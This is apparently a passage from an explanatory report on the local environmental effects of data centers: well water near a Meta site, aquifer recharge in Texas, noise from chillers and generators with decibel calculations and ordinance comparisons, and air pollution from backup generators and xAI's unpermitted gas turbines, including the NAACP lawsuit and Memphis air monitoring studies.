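Meta calls the lawsuit baseless. The company says a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' properties. It also says all the water for construction and operation came from a local utility. WSB-TV (2026) reports that the data center uses about 102,000 gallons a day, or 2% of the county's total. If Meta did not pump groundwater at the site, a cone of depression is an unlikely cause. Builders sometimes pump water out of excavations, which can temporarily lower the water level in nearby wells, but the news accounts mention no such pumping.

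The Morrises do have sediment in their water. A reporter for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution saw jars of muddy water from their filter, which they flush every two days. Victor Chafin, a neighbor, told WSB-TV that his well used to get muddy after some rains and now gets muddy after even a little rain, but he could not say that Meta was responsible. A homeowner across the street said their well water was fine.

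Mud that appears after rain suggests that surface water is getting into a well quickly, perhaps through a damaged casing or cracks in the rock. Construction could have opened such a path or sent more muddy runoff toward it, but a path can also form as a well ages. Blasting might shake sediment loose inside a well. Meta's study does not rule this out, because it could happen whichever way the groundwater flows. Differences between neighbors are hard to interpret because their wells may have different depths and casings.

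The timing supports the families' account, but the news accounts include no measurements of sediment or water levels from before 2018. Without such measurements, the best evidence would come from inspecting the wells and comparing any records of muddy water with the dates of blasting and heavy rain. After Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez showed a jar of the water at a congressional hearing in May 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency promised to investigate. The agency later wrote that neither it nor the state regulates private drinking water wells.

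### The recharge zone in Hood County, Texas

In Hood County, Texas, Sailfish Development wants to build nine data center campuses, with a combined capacity of up to 5,000 MW, on about 2,600 acres near the town of Tolar. According to The Texas Tribune, residents say the site lies in a recharge zone, an area where water seeps into the ground and refills the Upper Trinity Aquifer. They warn that the project could pave more than 1,000 acres and use up to 1 million gallons of water a day. The article cites no hydrologist on these points. County commissioners voted 3–2 against a six-month pause that would have given them time to study the water supply.

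Rain that falls on a recharge zone can soak down into the aquifer, but pavement blocks it. Each inch of annual recharge lost across 1,000 acres is 27 million gallons, or about 74,000 gallons a day. Paving that area would have to block more than 13 inches of recharge a year to reduce the aquifer's supply as much as pumping 1 million gallons a day. So if the project took its water from the same aquifer, the pumping would probably matter more than the pavement, especially if runoff could soak in nearby. Spilled diesel would be a separate danger, because pollution can also reach groundwater more easily in a recharge zone.

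One million gallons a day is also very little for a project of this size. Removing all the heat from 5,000 MW by evaporation would take about 62 million gallons a day, so the residents' figure is realistic only if the campuses rely almost entirely on dry cooling. To judge the risk, the county would need to know how the developer plans to cool the buildings and where the water would come from.

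## Noise from fans, chillers and generators

Most complaints about noise from data centers concern a steady hum from cooling equipment. Dry cooling can save groundwater, but it relies on large outdoor fans that may run day and night. Twenty chillers can produce 54 dBA at a home 800 feet away, which is within the limit in Loudoun County, Virginia, but well over the night limit in Illinois. The dBA scale adjusts decibels to match human hearing by giving less weight to low-pitched sound, so a site can meet a dBA limit and still keep its neighbors awake. Studies link traffic and aircraft noise to poor sleep and heart disease, but there seem to be no comparable studies of people who live near data centers.

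### What makes the noise, and when

Whenever the servers need cooling, fans push air through the building, and chillers on the roof or in the yard run compressors and more fans. The noise can be loudest in mild weather, when some sites cool with outdoor air. Residents near one such site in Loudoun County said the noise peaked at about 50°F, according to *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024). Transformers hum all day and night, mainly at 120 hertz (Hz), or vibrations per second.

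Backup generators are louder than fans and chillers but run much less. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, reports that operators typically test each one for 10 to 30 minutes a month and for one to four hours once a year. Most operators had no more than two outages per site in two years, and nearly all of those lasted one to five hours. Because operators stagger the tests, neighbors may hear generators more often than each one runs. The median Virginia site has 35 generators, and testing them one at a time for 30 minutes each takes 17.5 hours a month.

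Some sites make their own power with gas turbines, which run continuously and also pollute the air. Examples are a campus in Sterling, Virginia, owned by the developer Vantage, and the turbine plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that serves Elon Musk's company xAI. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026), a Harvard review of the evidence, compares the low-pitched noise from such sites to that of a power plant.

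### How sound adds up and fades

Decibels (dB) are logarithmic. An increase of 10 dB means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two equal machines are therefore only 3 dB louder than one. For N equal sources:

total level = level of one source + 10 log10(N)

Sound from a small source spreads over a larger area as it travels, and loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles:

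level at distance r = level at distance r₀ − 20 log10(r ÷ r₀)

Suppose a site has 20 chillers, each of which produces 65 dBA at 50 feet. Together they produce 65 + 10 log10(20) = 78 dBA at that distance. Moving from 50 to 800 feet doubles the distance four times, which lowers the level by 24 dB to about 54 dBA.

| Limit or guideline at night | Level | Distance at which the 20 chillers would meet it |
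|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 55 dBA | 700 feet |
| Aurora, Illinois | 46 dBA | 2,000 feet |
| State of Illinois | about 44 dBA | 2,500 feet |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 40 dBA | 4,000 feet |

Aurora's limit applies at the data center's property line, not at the nearest home, according to WGLT's *How Aurora and DeKalb are dealing with data centers*. The state figure is converted from separate limits for each pitch. The conversion appears in WorkingBuildings' *Project Heartland Environmental Noise Study* (2026), a consultant's report on a proposed campus in Coal City, Illinois. The WHO figure is a recommended yearly average for outdoor noise at night.

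Real sites can be louder or quieter than the example. Without silencers, each of the Coal City chillers would produce about 73 dBA at 50 feet, so the example's 65 dBA would require some quieting. Noise from a long row of fans drops by only about 3 dB with each doubling of distance until the listener is well away from the row. But walls and buildings can block part of the sound.

Hills also affect how noise spreads. Buxton (2026), in *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*, simulated a 100 Hz hum spreading from a site under construction in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. In the simulation, slopes facing the site received more sound than distance alone would predict, while land behind a ridge received much less. Night air, which is often warmer above than at the ground, bent sound back down and added 2 to 3 dB in places. Buxton expects trees to make little difference, because a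 100 Hz sound wave is about 11 feet long and passes around leaves and twigs. The model predicts where the hum would spread but not how loud it would be, because Buxton had to assume the strength of the source.

The City of Aurora's *Zoning Ordinance Proposed Changes*, a February 2026 briefing, gives the distance rule as a 6 dB reduction for every 50 feet. That is wrong as a general rule, because the noise would then fall by 90 dB between 50 and 800 feet and all 20 chillers would be inaudible.

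### Why a site can meet the limit and still disturb people

A fan makes a tone at the rate its blades pass a fixed point. The frequency in hertz is the number of blades times the revolutions per minute, divided by 60, so a six-blade fan turning at 1,180 revolutions per minute hums at 118 Hz. Consultants found a tone at that frequency in news footage of a data center near Williston, North Dakota, and used it to work out what kind of fan the site probably had.

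Low-pitched sound fades less in air than high-pitched sound, bends around barriers and passes more easily through house walls. It is also harder to silence. The table breaks down WorkingBuildings' figures for Coal City by pitch. The last column gives the loudest level the consultants predict at any nearby home after the developer adds silencers and barriers.

| Frequency | Discount in dBA | Reduction from a 60-inch silencer | Illinois night limit | Loudest predicted level at a home |
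|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 Hz | 26 dB | 10 dB | 61 dB | 52 dB |
| 125 Hz | 16 dB | 12 dB | 55 dB | 51 dB |
| 250 Hz | 9 dB | 19 dB | 47 dB | 40 dB |
| 500 Hz | 3 dB | 31 dB | 40 dB | 39 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 dB | 39 dB | 35 dB | 35 dB |

The silencer reduces the noise from a chiller's air outlet by about 26 dBA, but reduces its hum at 125 Hz by only 12 dB. Most of the remaining sound is low-pitched, and the dBA scale gives less weight to low pitches because human ears are less sensitive to them. The scale does not adjust for a tone that never stops.

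A steady tone is easier to notice than the changing sound of traffic, especially after traffic dies down. International standards therefore add 3 to 6 dB to the measured level when a sound contains an audible tone. At two of the three spots that WorkingBuildings monitored in Coal City, background noise fell to 28 dBA at night. The predicted 41 dBA at the nearest homes would meet the state limit of about 44 dBA but would be 13 dB above the background in the quietest hour, or more than twice as loud.

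### Limits that count low-pitched sound

Illinois sets a separate limit for each of nine frequency bands, so a hum can break the state's rules even when the overall reading is low. For example, a single 58 dB tone at 125 Hz measures only 42 dBA. It would meet a 44 dBA limit but exceed the state's 55 dB limit for that band.

The Coal City plan also leaves little room for error. Its predicted overall level is 3 dB under the limit, but in the 1,000 Hz band the predicted level at two homes equals the limit. Bray and Dominici estimate that such predictions can realistically be off by 5 to 8 dB in either direction, so only measurements after the campus opens could show whether it complies.

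Band limits are difficult to enforce. John Curley, Aurora's chief development services officer, told WGLT that the measuring equipment was very expensive and complex to run. Aurora has added simpler dBA limits of its own and now uses both.

Another option is a limit in dBC, a scale that discounts low-pitched sound much less than dBA does. Under a German standard, a dBC reading about 20 dB higher than the dBA reading is a warning that dBA alone does not describe the noise well. In December 2024, JLARC recommended that Virginia's legislature clarify that localities may set such limits. It also wanted localities to be able to put noise rules in their zoning codes, because state law caps the penalty for repeat violations of an ordinary noise ordinance at $500.

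Bray and Dominici want to add dBC and frequency readings, and to keep dBA because nearly all research on noise and health uses it.

Some places limit the increase over existing background noise, for instance to 10 dB, according to the acoustics consultancy Acentech. A 10 dB limit would allow only 38 dBA in Coal City's quietest hour, less than the level WorkingBuildings predicts. Such a rule also requires a record of the background noise before the data center was built. Turner (2026) examined 73 noise rules in Virginia in the commentary *The thousand-dollar line* and found that no locality required developers to measure background noise before building. Forty of the rules set no numerical limit, and only eight mentioned tones.

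### Measurements near real sites

JLARC found that at least 15 data center sites in Virginia, about 10% of those in operation, had disturbed their neighbors by late 2024. Local staff measured about 40 to 59 dBA at selected sites with complaints, usually below the local limits of 55 or 60 dBA. JLARC concluded that the noise bothered people more because it was constant than because it was loud. It expected more conflicts because 29% of data center properties were within 200 feet of land zoned for homes and newer buildings were larger.

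A taxpayer group, in a brief quoted by Broadband Breakfast, treats 40 to 59 decibels as typical of data centers and calls it "little more than a whisper" next to high-intensity sounds. But the readings came only from places where people had complained, so they do not describe a typical site, and they included traffic and all other sound. The group compares data centers with lawn mowers and jet takeoffs, which are much louder but soon stop.

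Outside Virginia, the evidence is mostly scattered readings. All but the Aurora figure in the table come from Bray and Dominici's review.

| Site | Place of reading | Level | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Great Oak, Virginia, before new fans | Neighborhood | 58–65 dBA | Mainly residents |
| The same site, after new fans | Neighborhood | 48–55 dBA | Mainly residents |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | A home's property line | 51–53 dBA | County supervisor |
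| xAI turbines, Southaven, Mississippi | Various | 39–70 dBA | Mayor |
| CyrusOne, Aurora, Illinois | A quarter mile away | about 62 dB | Resident |
| Microsoft, near Sydney, one generator | 3 feet | 75–77 dBA | Acoustics consultant |
| The same generator | 65–200 feet | 52–58 dBA | Acoustics consultant |

These figures aren't comparable enough to average or to rank the companies by, because the distances and methods differ and many readings came from consumer meters. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed noise measurements of any large American data center, and people rarely measure noise at quiet sites. Meta's data center in DeKalb, Illinois, about a mile from the nearest homes, was completely silent when WGLT's reporter visited, and the city manager said nobody had complained about it.

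The Sydney figures come from calibrated meters and also show a limit of the distance rule. By that rule, the noise should fall by about 26 dB between 3 and 65 feet, to roughly 50 dBA, but the consultants measured 52 to 58 dBA at 65 feet and beyond. The rule works when the source is small compared with the distance to the meter, and 3 feet is too close to a generator the size of a trailer.

The best before-and-after record comes from Great Oak, a neighborhood in Prince William County, Virginia. New fans at Amazon's data center, which residents think cost about $30 million, cut the noise by about 10 dB, but some people still complained of a hum. When the county's consultant monitored the neighborhood in April 2025, dBA levels mostly rose and fell with traffic, and the data center appeared to add 2 to 4 dB of low-pitched sound (Nelson 2025, *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*). A steady 55 Hz tone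 averaged 51 dB outdoors. Nelson estimated it at 39 dB inside a typical house, where people would probably hear it and might find it annoying, even though it would register as less than 15 dBA.

Much of the loudest noise came from sources other than the data center. A strong 90 Hz tone early on weekday mornings reportedly came from a rail yard. In a later presentation, Nelson Acoustics (2025) compared Great Oak with a place with no data center nearby and found the same traffic pattern. Residents may still have heard the hum, and Nelson thought that years of louder noise might have made them quicker to pick it out. But an inspector could not have proved from a single reading that the data center broke a limit.

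The same problem complicates the dispute over Prince William's noise rules. Residents and acoustics experts drew up limits for nine frequency bands, but the county raised every limit by 6 dB and then made the table advisory. Turner suspects that the county wanted to look friendly to business. According to Nelson's report, ordinary traffic elsewhere in the county could break very low limits, which is a technical argument against them. Both considerations may have influenced the county.

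Hums have also led to lawsuits. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, residents allege that a low hum from a Microsoft data center is a nuisance and lowers the value of their homes (Freedman, 2026, *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*). The hum is hard to measure. In 2024, JLARC found no evidence that data centers had reduced nearby home values in Virginia, though the state's tight housing market may have hidden an effect.

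### CyrusOne in Aurora

The developer CyrusOne owns Aurora's largest data center, a campus near Interstate 88 that dates from 2009. Complaints grew in April 2025, when a transformer problem forced the company to run nine backup generators for about four days. In May, CyrusOne (2026) promised a 23-foot concrete wall for the generators, quieter evening settings for the chillers and a plan to measure the sound.

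The company finished the generator walls in September 2025, but the hum continued. Fox 32 Chicago's *Data centers spark debate across Chicagoland* reports that Laura Evans, who lives behind the campus, told a council meeting in neighboring Naperville in January 2026 that "the chillers are what's killer". She said she woke a couple of times a night. In March she said she could hear the chiller fans even in the shower, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers*. A constant hum is much more likely to come from the cooling equipment than from the generators CBS named, which run mainly during tests, repairs and outages.

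The chillers are about 50 feet up, so a wall or a row of trees on the ground blocks little of their noise. Curley told WGLT that some of the closest residents may hear less than people a couple of blocks farther out. The edge of the roof probably shields the nearest homes.

CyrusOne put temporary walls around the rooftop chillers in June 2025. In 2026 it began replacing them with permanent walls and adding a silencer to each chiller. It finished the silencers on Building 3 in May. On Building 2, it planned to start taking the temporary walls out of service on June 22, but the first permanent panels didn't go up until August. WAND-TV's *Aurora residents say data center noise is disrupting daily life* describes residents' complaints in July of a constant hum. Building 2 may have had less noise protection then than it had the summer before. By September 3, it had new walls on three sides but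 no silencers yet.

CyrusOne's updates up to that date contain no decibel readings from before or after any of this work, so it is impossible to say how much quieter the campus has become. The Illinois Times published a resident's recording of a sound meter hovering around 62 decibels a quarter mile away. To make 62 dBA at that distance, the campus would need to produce about 90 dBA at 50 feet, as much noise as 50 Coal City chillers without silencers. That is possible for a large site, but the meter may also have picked up the interstate. On a calm, sunny day in the summer of 2026, WGLT's reporter found that nearby traffic was often louder than the data center. Readings at night, with the chillers at known settings, would be much more useful.

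### What noise does to health

JLARC found that data centers are not loud enough to damage their neighbors' hearing. The more likely harms are annoyance and lost sleep. People living near noisy sites in Virginia told JLARC about migraines, broken sleep and trouble concentrating, and some avoided their own yards. The Salt Lake Tribune's *I literally just leave my house* (2026) takes its title from a West Jordan, Utah, resident's description of how they cope.

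The evidence that environmental noise harms health is strong, but most of it concerns roads, railways and aircraft. Bray and Dominici cite WHO reviews that found more annoyance and disturbed sleep at higher noise levels. Studies also link long exposure to high blood pressure and heart disease. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) says noise above 65 dB is enough to raise stress and blood pressure. Most readings near data centers are lower than that, but a chiller may run all night, while the noise of a passing truck is brief.

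The day-night average, a common measure of noise, adds 10 dB to sound between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., according to Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026). A steady sound's day-night average is therefore 6.4 dB above its actual level, so the 54 dBA in the chiller example becomes about 60. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guideline for homes is a day-night average of 55 dB, which a steady sound meets only at about 49 dBA or less. The guideline includes a margin of safety and is not a legal standard.

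There is less research on low-pitched noise. Bray and Dominici cite a review in which observational studies consistently found more annoyance among people exposed to it, but only suggestive evidence of effects on sleep. Buxton cites an estimate that about 2.5% of people are unusually sensitive to low frequencies, which may help explain why one person in a house cannot sleep while another hears nothing.

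Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed study of data centers that compared neighbors' health with measured noise. Such a study would be hard to do well because many sites are near highways or in poorer areas, where people may have worse health for other reasons. People also find noise more annoying when they distrust its source or think the approval was unfair, and both feelings were common at the July hearings. The annoyance is still real, but decibels alone cannot predict it.

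A data center that is clearly audible in bedrooms at night is therefore likely to harm some people's sleep. The claim that it will cause heart disease is much weaker, because it relies on findings about traffic noise, which is a different kind of sound.

### Infrasound

Some opponents also blame infrasound, sound below about 20 Hz, for headaches, nausea and anxiety. Data centers could produce infrasound. *Analysis of Noise Generated by Wind Turbines* (Staniek and Miterska, 2025) lists industrial fans and ventilation systems among its sources. A six-blade fan makes a tone below 20 Hz if it turns fewer than 200 times a minute, as some large cooling-tower fans do.

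It is unclear whether low-frequency sound from data centers reaches homes at levels that matter. Most people need nearly 80 dB to hear a tone at 20 Hz, and more at lower frequencies. At Great Oak, Nelson found low-frequency sound too weak to cause vibration that people could feel. Great Oak is only one site and has no gas turbines, so this finding cannot rule out a problem elsewhere. The City of Linn Valley's *Noise & Infrasound*, a guide for residents, says officials should take reported symptoms seriously but that symptoms alone do not prove the cause.

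The viral claim that data centers produce "96 decibels, 24 hours a day", which the City of Linn Valley also addresses, is unrealistic for a neighborhood. That level is close to the 85 to 95 dBA that vendors and trade publications report inside air-cooled server halls. In the chiller example, the level has already dropped to 78 dBA at 50 feet.

An ordinary dBA meter cannot settle a dispute about infrasound because it gives those frequencies even less weight than a hum. Bray and Dominici propose recording every frequency band for at least 72 hours, inside and outside bedrooms, and comparing the results with recordings from a similar place away from the data center. If the operator agrees to switch off some equipment temporarily, the readings could also show which sounds stop.

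## Air pollution from backup generators and on-site gas turbines

Diesel backup generators produce a lot of pollution for each hour they run, but most run for only a few hours a year. On-site gas turbines that power a data center burn more cleanly but run day and night, so they can emit far more over a year. The largest known dispute is over 69 turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI installed without air permits in Southaven, Mississippi. Studies near xAI's first site, in neighboring Memphis, found little change in average pollution, but their only direct measurements lasted two days.

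### Three sources of exhaust

Backup generators at data centers run during tests and power failures. Some data centers also have their own gas turbines, because the grid cannot supply them yet or the company does not want to wait. Power plants burn more fuel to serve data centers that use the grid, and their exhaust reaches people who may live hundreds of miles from the servers.

The exhaust pollutants that matter most for health are nitrogen oxides (NOx) and fine particles, called PM2.5 because they are less than 2.5 micrometers across. Nitrogen dioxide, a type of NOx, irritates the airways and can worsen asthma. NOx also helps form ozone and more fine particles downwind. PM2.5 gets deep into the lungs and into the bloodstream, and raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

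A simple formula gives the amount from any of these sources:

emissions = power × hours × emission factor

The emission factor is the weight of pollutant emitted per kilowatt-hour generated. A site that ran 24 diesel generators of 3 MW each at full power for 50 hours a year would generate 72 MW × 50 hours = 3,600 megawatt-hours, or 3.6 million kilowatt-hours.

At the older US standard: 3.6 million × 6.4 grams = 23 tonnes of NOx

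At the strictest US standard: 3.6 million × 0.67 grams = 2.4 tonnes of NOx

Both factors are US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits for large generator engines. The older limit, Tier 2, covers NOx and unburned hydrocarbons together, so 23 tonnes slightly overstates the NOx. The strictest, Tier 4, also cuts the limit for particles from 0.20 to 0.03 grams, which would reduce the site's yearly total from about 720 kilograms to 110. Federal rules require emergency generators to meet only Tier 2, so neighbors will be assured of Tier 4 generators only if a state permit or an agreement with the developer requires them.

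### Hours allowed and hours run

EPA rules let an emergency generator run up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance and set no limit during emergencies. Regulators often assume 500 hours of operation a year when they estimate the most such a generator could emit.

Actual use is usually much lower. The monthly and yearly tests that JLARC found typical in Virginia total 3 to 10 hours a year per generator, and outages at most sites would add no more than about 5 hours.

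| Hours a year | Basis | NOx from 24 generators, older standard | Strictest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–15 | Typical use in Virginia | 1.4–6.9 tonnes | 0.1–0.7 tonnes |
| 50 | The example | 23 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes |
| 100 | Federal limit for tests and maintenance | 46 tonnes | 4.8 tonnes |
| 500 | Common assumption in permits | 230 tonnes | 24 tonnes |

A resident who quotes a permit and a developer who quotes last year's records can therefore give figures that differ by a factor of 30 or more, and both can be correct. The permit figure is still useful because generators can use many of their permitted hours in a single bad year. If the nine generators that CyrusOne ran for about four days in Aurora each produced 3 MW at the older emissions standard, they emitted up to 17 tonnes of NOx, more than twice what all 24 generators in the example would emit in a typical year.

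### How exhaust reaches neighbors

Hot exhaust rises from a stack and mixes with cleaner air as it drifts with the wind. Power plants have tall stacks, so their exhaust is usually well diluted by the time it reaches the ground. Generator stacks are much shorter, and wind passing over a large building can pull their exhaust down toward the street. On calm nights, cold air can also trap pollution near the ground, especially in a valley. Councilor Kristen Mello worried about this in Westfield.

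Backup generators can emit far more during an outage than during a test. A 3 MW generator at the older standard emits about 19 kilograms of NOx an hour, so a half-hour test releases about 10. The operator can test one generator at a time and avoid days when the air is already bad. In an outage, all 24 generators may start at once and release about 460 kilograms an hour until the outage ends. The operator can't schedule outages to avoid bad air, and some occur during heat waves, when ozone is often high.

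Most generators that meet the strictest standard rely on a catalyst that removes NOx only once the exhaust is hot. In a 15-minute test at low power, the catalyst may remove little NOx, so the generator can emit much more than 0.67 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Air quality standards can also miss brief peaks in pollution. The federal one-hour limit for nitrogen dioxide excludes the seven worst days of a typical year, and EPA guidance lets states leave rarely used generators out of the modeling for that limit. A neighborhood could have two days of heavy fumes during an outage and still meet the standard.

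### Generator disputes in West Chicago, Naperville and Lowell

The July dispute in West Chicago, Illinois, involved a single diesel backup generator. Colovore asked the Illinois Environmental Protection Agency for permission to operate it, 60185 reported, and a council member learned of the data center from that request. A 3 MW generator run for 50 hours a year at the older standard would emit just under a tonne of NOx. The exhaust could still bother people next door during a test, but it is unlikely to affect air quality across the city.

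In nearby Naperville, the developer Karis Critical first proposed 24 generators. Ian Holzhauer, a city council member, compared their size to that of locomotives and noted that they would be close to a Montessori school, a place of worship and a sensory garden for children with autism, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Naperville City Council meets to consider controversial proposed data center*. Karis later limited the site to 36 MW and cut the number of generators to 16, including 12 for backup. If all the generators were the same size and ran for the same hours, this would have cut emissions by a third.

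The council rejected the project 6 to 1 in January 2026. Karis's lawyer had asked for a delay to present new modeling of how the exhaust would spread, but the council voted without it, according to The Real Deal's *Naperville kills Karis Critical’s data center plan after neighborhood revolt*. Council members also objected to the strain on the power supply and the loss of land that the city's plan set aside for housing. The vote therefore doesn't establish that the generators would have been harmful.

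In Lowell, Massachusetts, the Markley Group runs a data center next to homes. Jake Fortes, whose yard borders the building, said diesel fumes from its smokestack kept people from enjoying the outdoors. He and a Yale University law clinic are challenging the state's approval of Markley's earlier requests for more generators. They claim that the company made its emissions look lower than they were, according to WBUR's *Opposition to data centers grows in Mass. cities and towns*.

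Markley had also asked the city for permission to store roughly 100,000 more gallons of diesel, but withdrew the request. In early 2026 the City Council voted 10–0 for a one-year moratorium, CommonWealth Beacon reported. Stored diesel does not pollute the air unless it leaks or evaporates. A large generator makes about 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon, so burning 100,000 gallons would run the 24 generators in the example for about 19 hours and release about 9 tonnes of NOx at the older standard. The size of the tanks therefore shows how long an outage the company is preparing for, but not how much diesel it burns in a normal year, which test logs and fuel purchases would show.

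### Why turbines emit more over a year

xAI's turbines in Southaven supply Colossus 2, a data center just across the state line in Memphis. The civil rights group NAACP alleges that the first 27 could produce at least 495 MW and emit about 1,700 US tons of NOx a year, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Running at full power all year, they would produce 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours, so the allegation implies about 0.36 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. That is about half the strictest limit for diesel generators, but the turbines can run for 8,760 hours a year.

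The table applies the formula to 72 MW from four sources. The figure for average power plants is approximate.

| Source of 72 MW | Hours a year | NOx per kilowatt-hour | NOx a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel backup generators, older standard | 50 | 6.4 g | 23 tonnes |
| Average US power plants | 8,760 | about 0.2 g | about 130 tonnes |
| xAI's first 27 Southaven turbines, as alleged | 8,760 | 0.36 g | about 230 tonnes |
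| xAI's 41 permanent turbines, at the draft permit limit | 8,760 | 0.037 g | about 23 tonnes |

The last row shows how far pollution controls can reduce emissions. xAI plans a permanent plant of 1,200 MW, and the draft permit limited it to 423 tons of NOx a year, according to AI Directory, a website about AI tools. That limit is a quarter of the alleged emissions of the first 27 turbines, although the plant would have more than twice their capacity. If the plant ran below full power, it could emit more per kilowatt-hour and still stay within the limit.

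The particle figures are harder to compare. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* puts the 27 turbines' potential PM2.5 emissions at 180 tons a year, while the proposed permit for the 41 turbines allowed nearly 20 tons a year. NOx catalysts do little to remove particles, so much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions.

### How 69 turbines ran without permits

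xAI's first Memphis data center opened in September 2024. Its gas turbines had started running before the company applied for air permits. The Shelby County Health Department later approved 15 turbines there, according to 512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests*. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, says xAI had installed at least 35.

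Something similar happened in Southaven. In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI it needed no permits for the turbines because they were on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months. The company brought in 18 that August and had 46 by May 2026. By July there were 69, and the state had not required notice of the additions, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

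On July 30, the department set dates for retiring all 69 turbines. It let 13 of them run past the 12-month limit because the permanent turbines were late. Most must shut down by April 2027, and the last by July 14, 2027. The extension weakens the case for calling the turbines temporary, since the department had made its exemption depend on the 12-month limit.

The Clean Air Act requires a pollution source as large as xAI's turbines to use the "best available control technology", which for gas turbines usually means a catalyst that turns NOx into nitrogen and water. The NAACP (2026) argues in its complaint that xAI avoided this requirement by never applying for a permit. In July, xAI said it was investing in new emission controls for the trailer-mounted turbines.

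The state's permit board voted unanimously in March 2026 to issue a permit for the 41 permanent turbines. The permit requires pollution controls, Mississippi Free Press reported. The NAACP and two other groups have appealed the decision.

### The Clean Air Act lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked for an immediate order to shut down the turbines. The NAACP argued that machines weighing 200,000 pounds and more than 100 feet long are not really mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

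The US Justice Department sided with xAI in the NAACP's pollution lawsuit, calling the data center a matter of national security because the military uses xAI's chatbot, Grok. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused its request to dismiss it (Katherine Lin, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

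On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state's advice to xAI did not bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

xAI's defense on air quality is that the Memphis and Southaven area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and PM2.5, and that monitoring and modeling show that the turbines cause no violations. It told an appeals court on October 12 that it had already removed nearly a dozen turbines, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Even if the air does meet the standards, that does not settle the permit question. The Clean Air Act requires a large new source to get a permit before construction,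 partly so that regulators can check its effect on the air in advance.

### What measurements in Memphis found

The most detailed air data near any data center appear to come from xAI's first Memphis site. In The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, University of Memphis researchers describe how they modeled the spread of the exhaust, compared satellite estimates of PM2.5 from before and after the opening, and checked the model against two days of ground measurements in June 2025. They focused on Boxtown, 2.5 miles from the site, and another neighborhood 6.8 miles away.

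The model predicted that PM2.5 would rise by about 1% and that nitrogen dioxide would be well below the national standard. The satellite data showed no significant change in PM2.5, and the ground readings were close to the model's predictions. But PM2.5 in the area was above the national limit before any increase.

The model used emission figures that xAI supplied, so its conclusion holds only if they are accurate, as The Daily Memphian emphasized in *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are*. The researchers also assumed that the turbines worked normally. The two days of ground readings appear to be the ones the city commissioned. John Walke, a clean-air lawyer, told MLK50, a Memphis news site, that the wind on those days was blowing the wrong way for monitors to pick up high concentrations. If so, the readings are weak evidence about air quality in Boxtown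 on days when the exhaust blows toward it.

University of Tennessee researchers found a larger effect on nitrogen dioxide. Their satellite analysis for TIME found that average levels in South Memphis had risen by 3% since June 2024. Peak levels rose by 79% immediately around the data center and by 9% in Boxtown. Gas turbines emit much more NOx than particles, so nitrogen dioxide can rise while PM2.5 barely changes.

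The 79% figure should also be treated with caution because these satellites typically pass over once a day and measure all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and space, averaged over several square miles. A few still days or a busy period at another factory can greatly change the peaks. Turbine exhaust would produce the observed pattern of large increases at the site and small ones farther away, but the satellites do not measure how much nitrogen dioxide people breathed.

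The evidence suggests that the first site had a small effect on average pollution in Boxtown and possibly a larger one on short peaks near the turbines. It doesn't establish the effect in Southaven, where there were far more turbines and homes stand half a mile away. A better test would measure nitrogen dioxide and PM2.5 upwind and downwind for at least a year and compare the readings with records of which turbines were running. The Southwest Memphis neighborhoods closest to xAI had no permanent monitors during the university team's study. A local group, Memphis Community Against Pollution, has set aside $250,000 for its own study, which will include monitoring.

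### Estimates of the health costs

Most dollar figures for harm from data center pollution come from models. A typical model estimates how much a site's emissions raise PM2.5 in each area, including particles that form later from NOx. It multiplies the increase by the number of people there and by the extra risk of death or illness found in earlier studies. It then assigns a dollar value to each case. The value for an early death is more than $10 million, so deaths usually make up most of the total.

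*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, projecting that pollution linked to US data centers could cost the public more than $20 billion a year by 2030, at the upper end of its range. Most of that cost would come from power plants rather than on-site generators. The paper puts the cost of pollution from backup generators in Northern Virginia at $220 million to $300 million a year, spread over several states.

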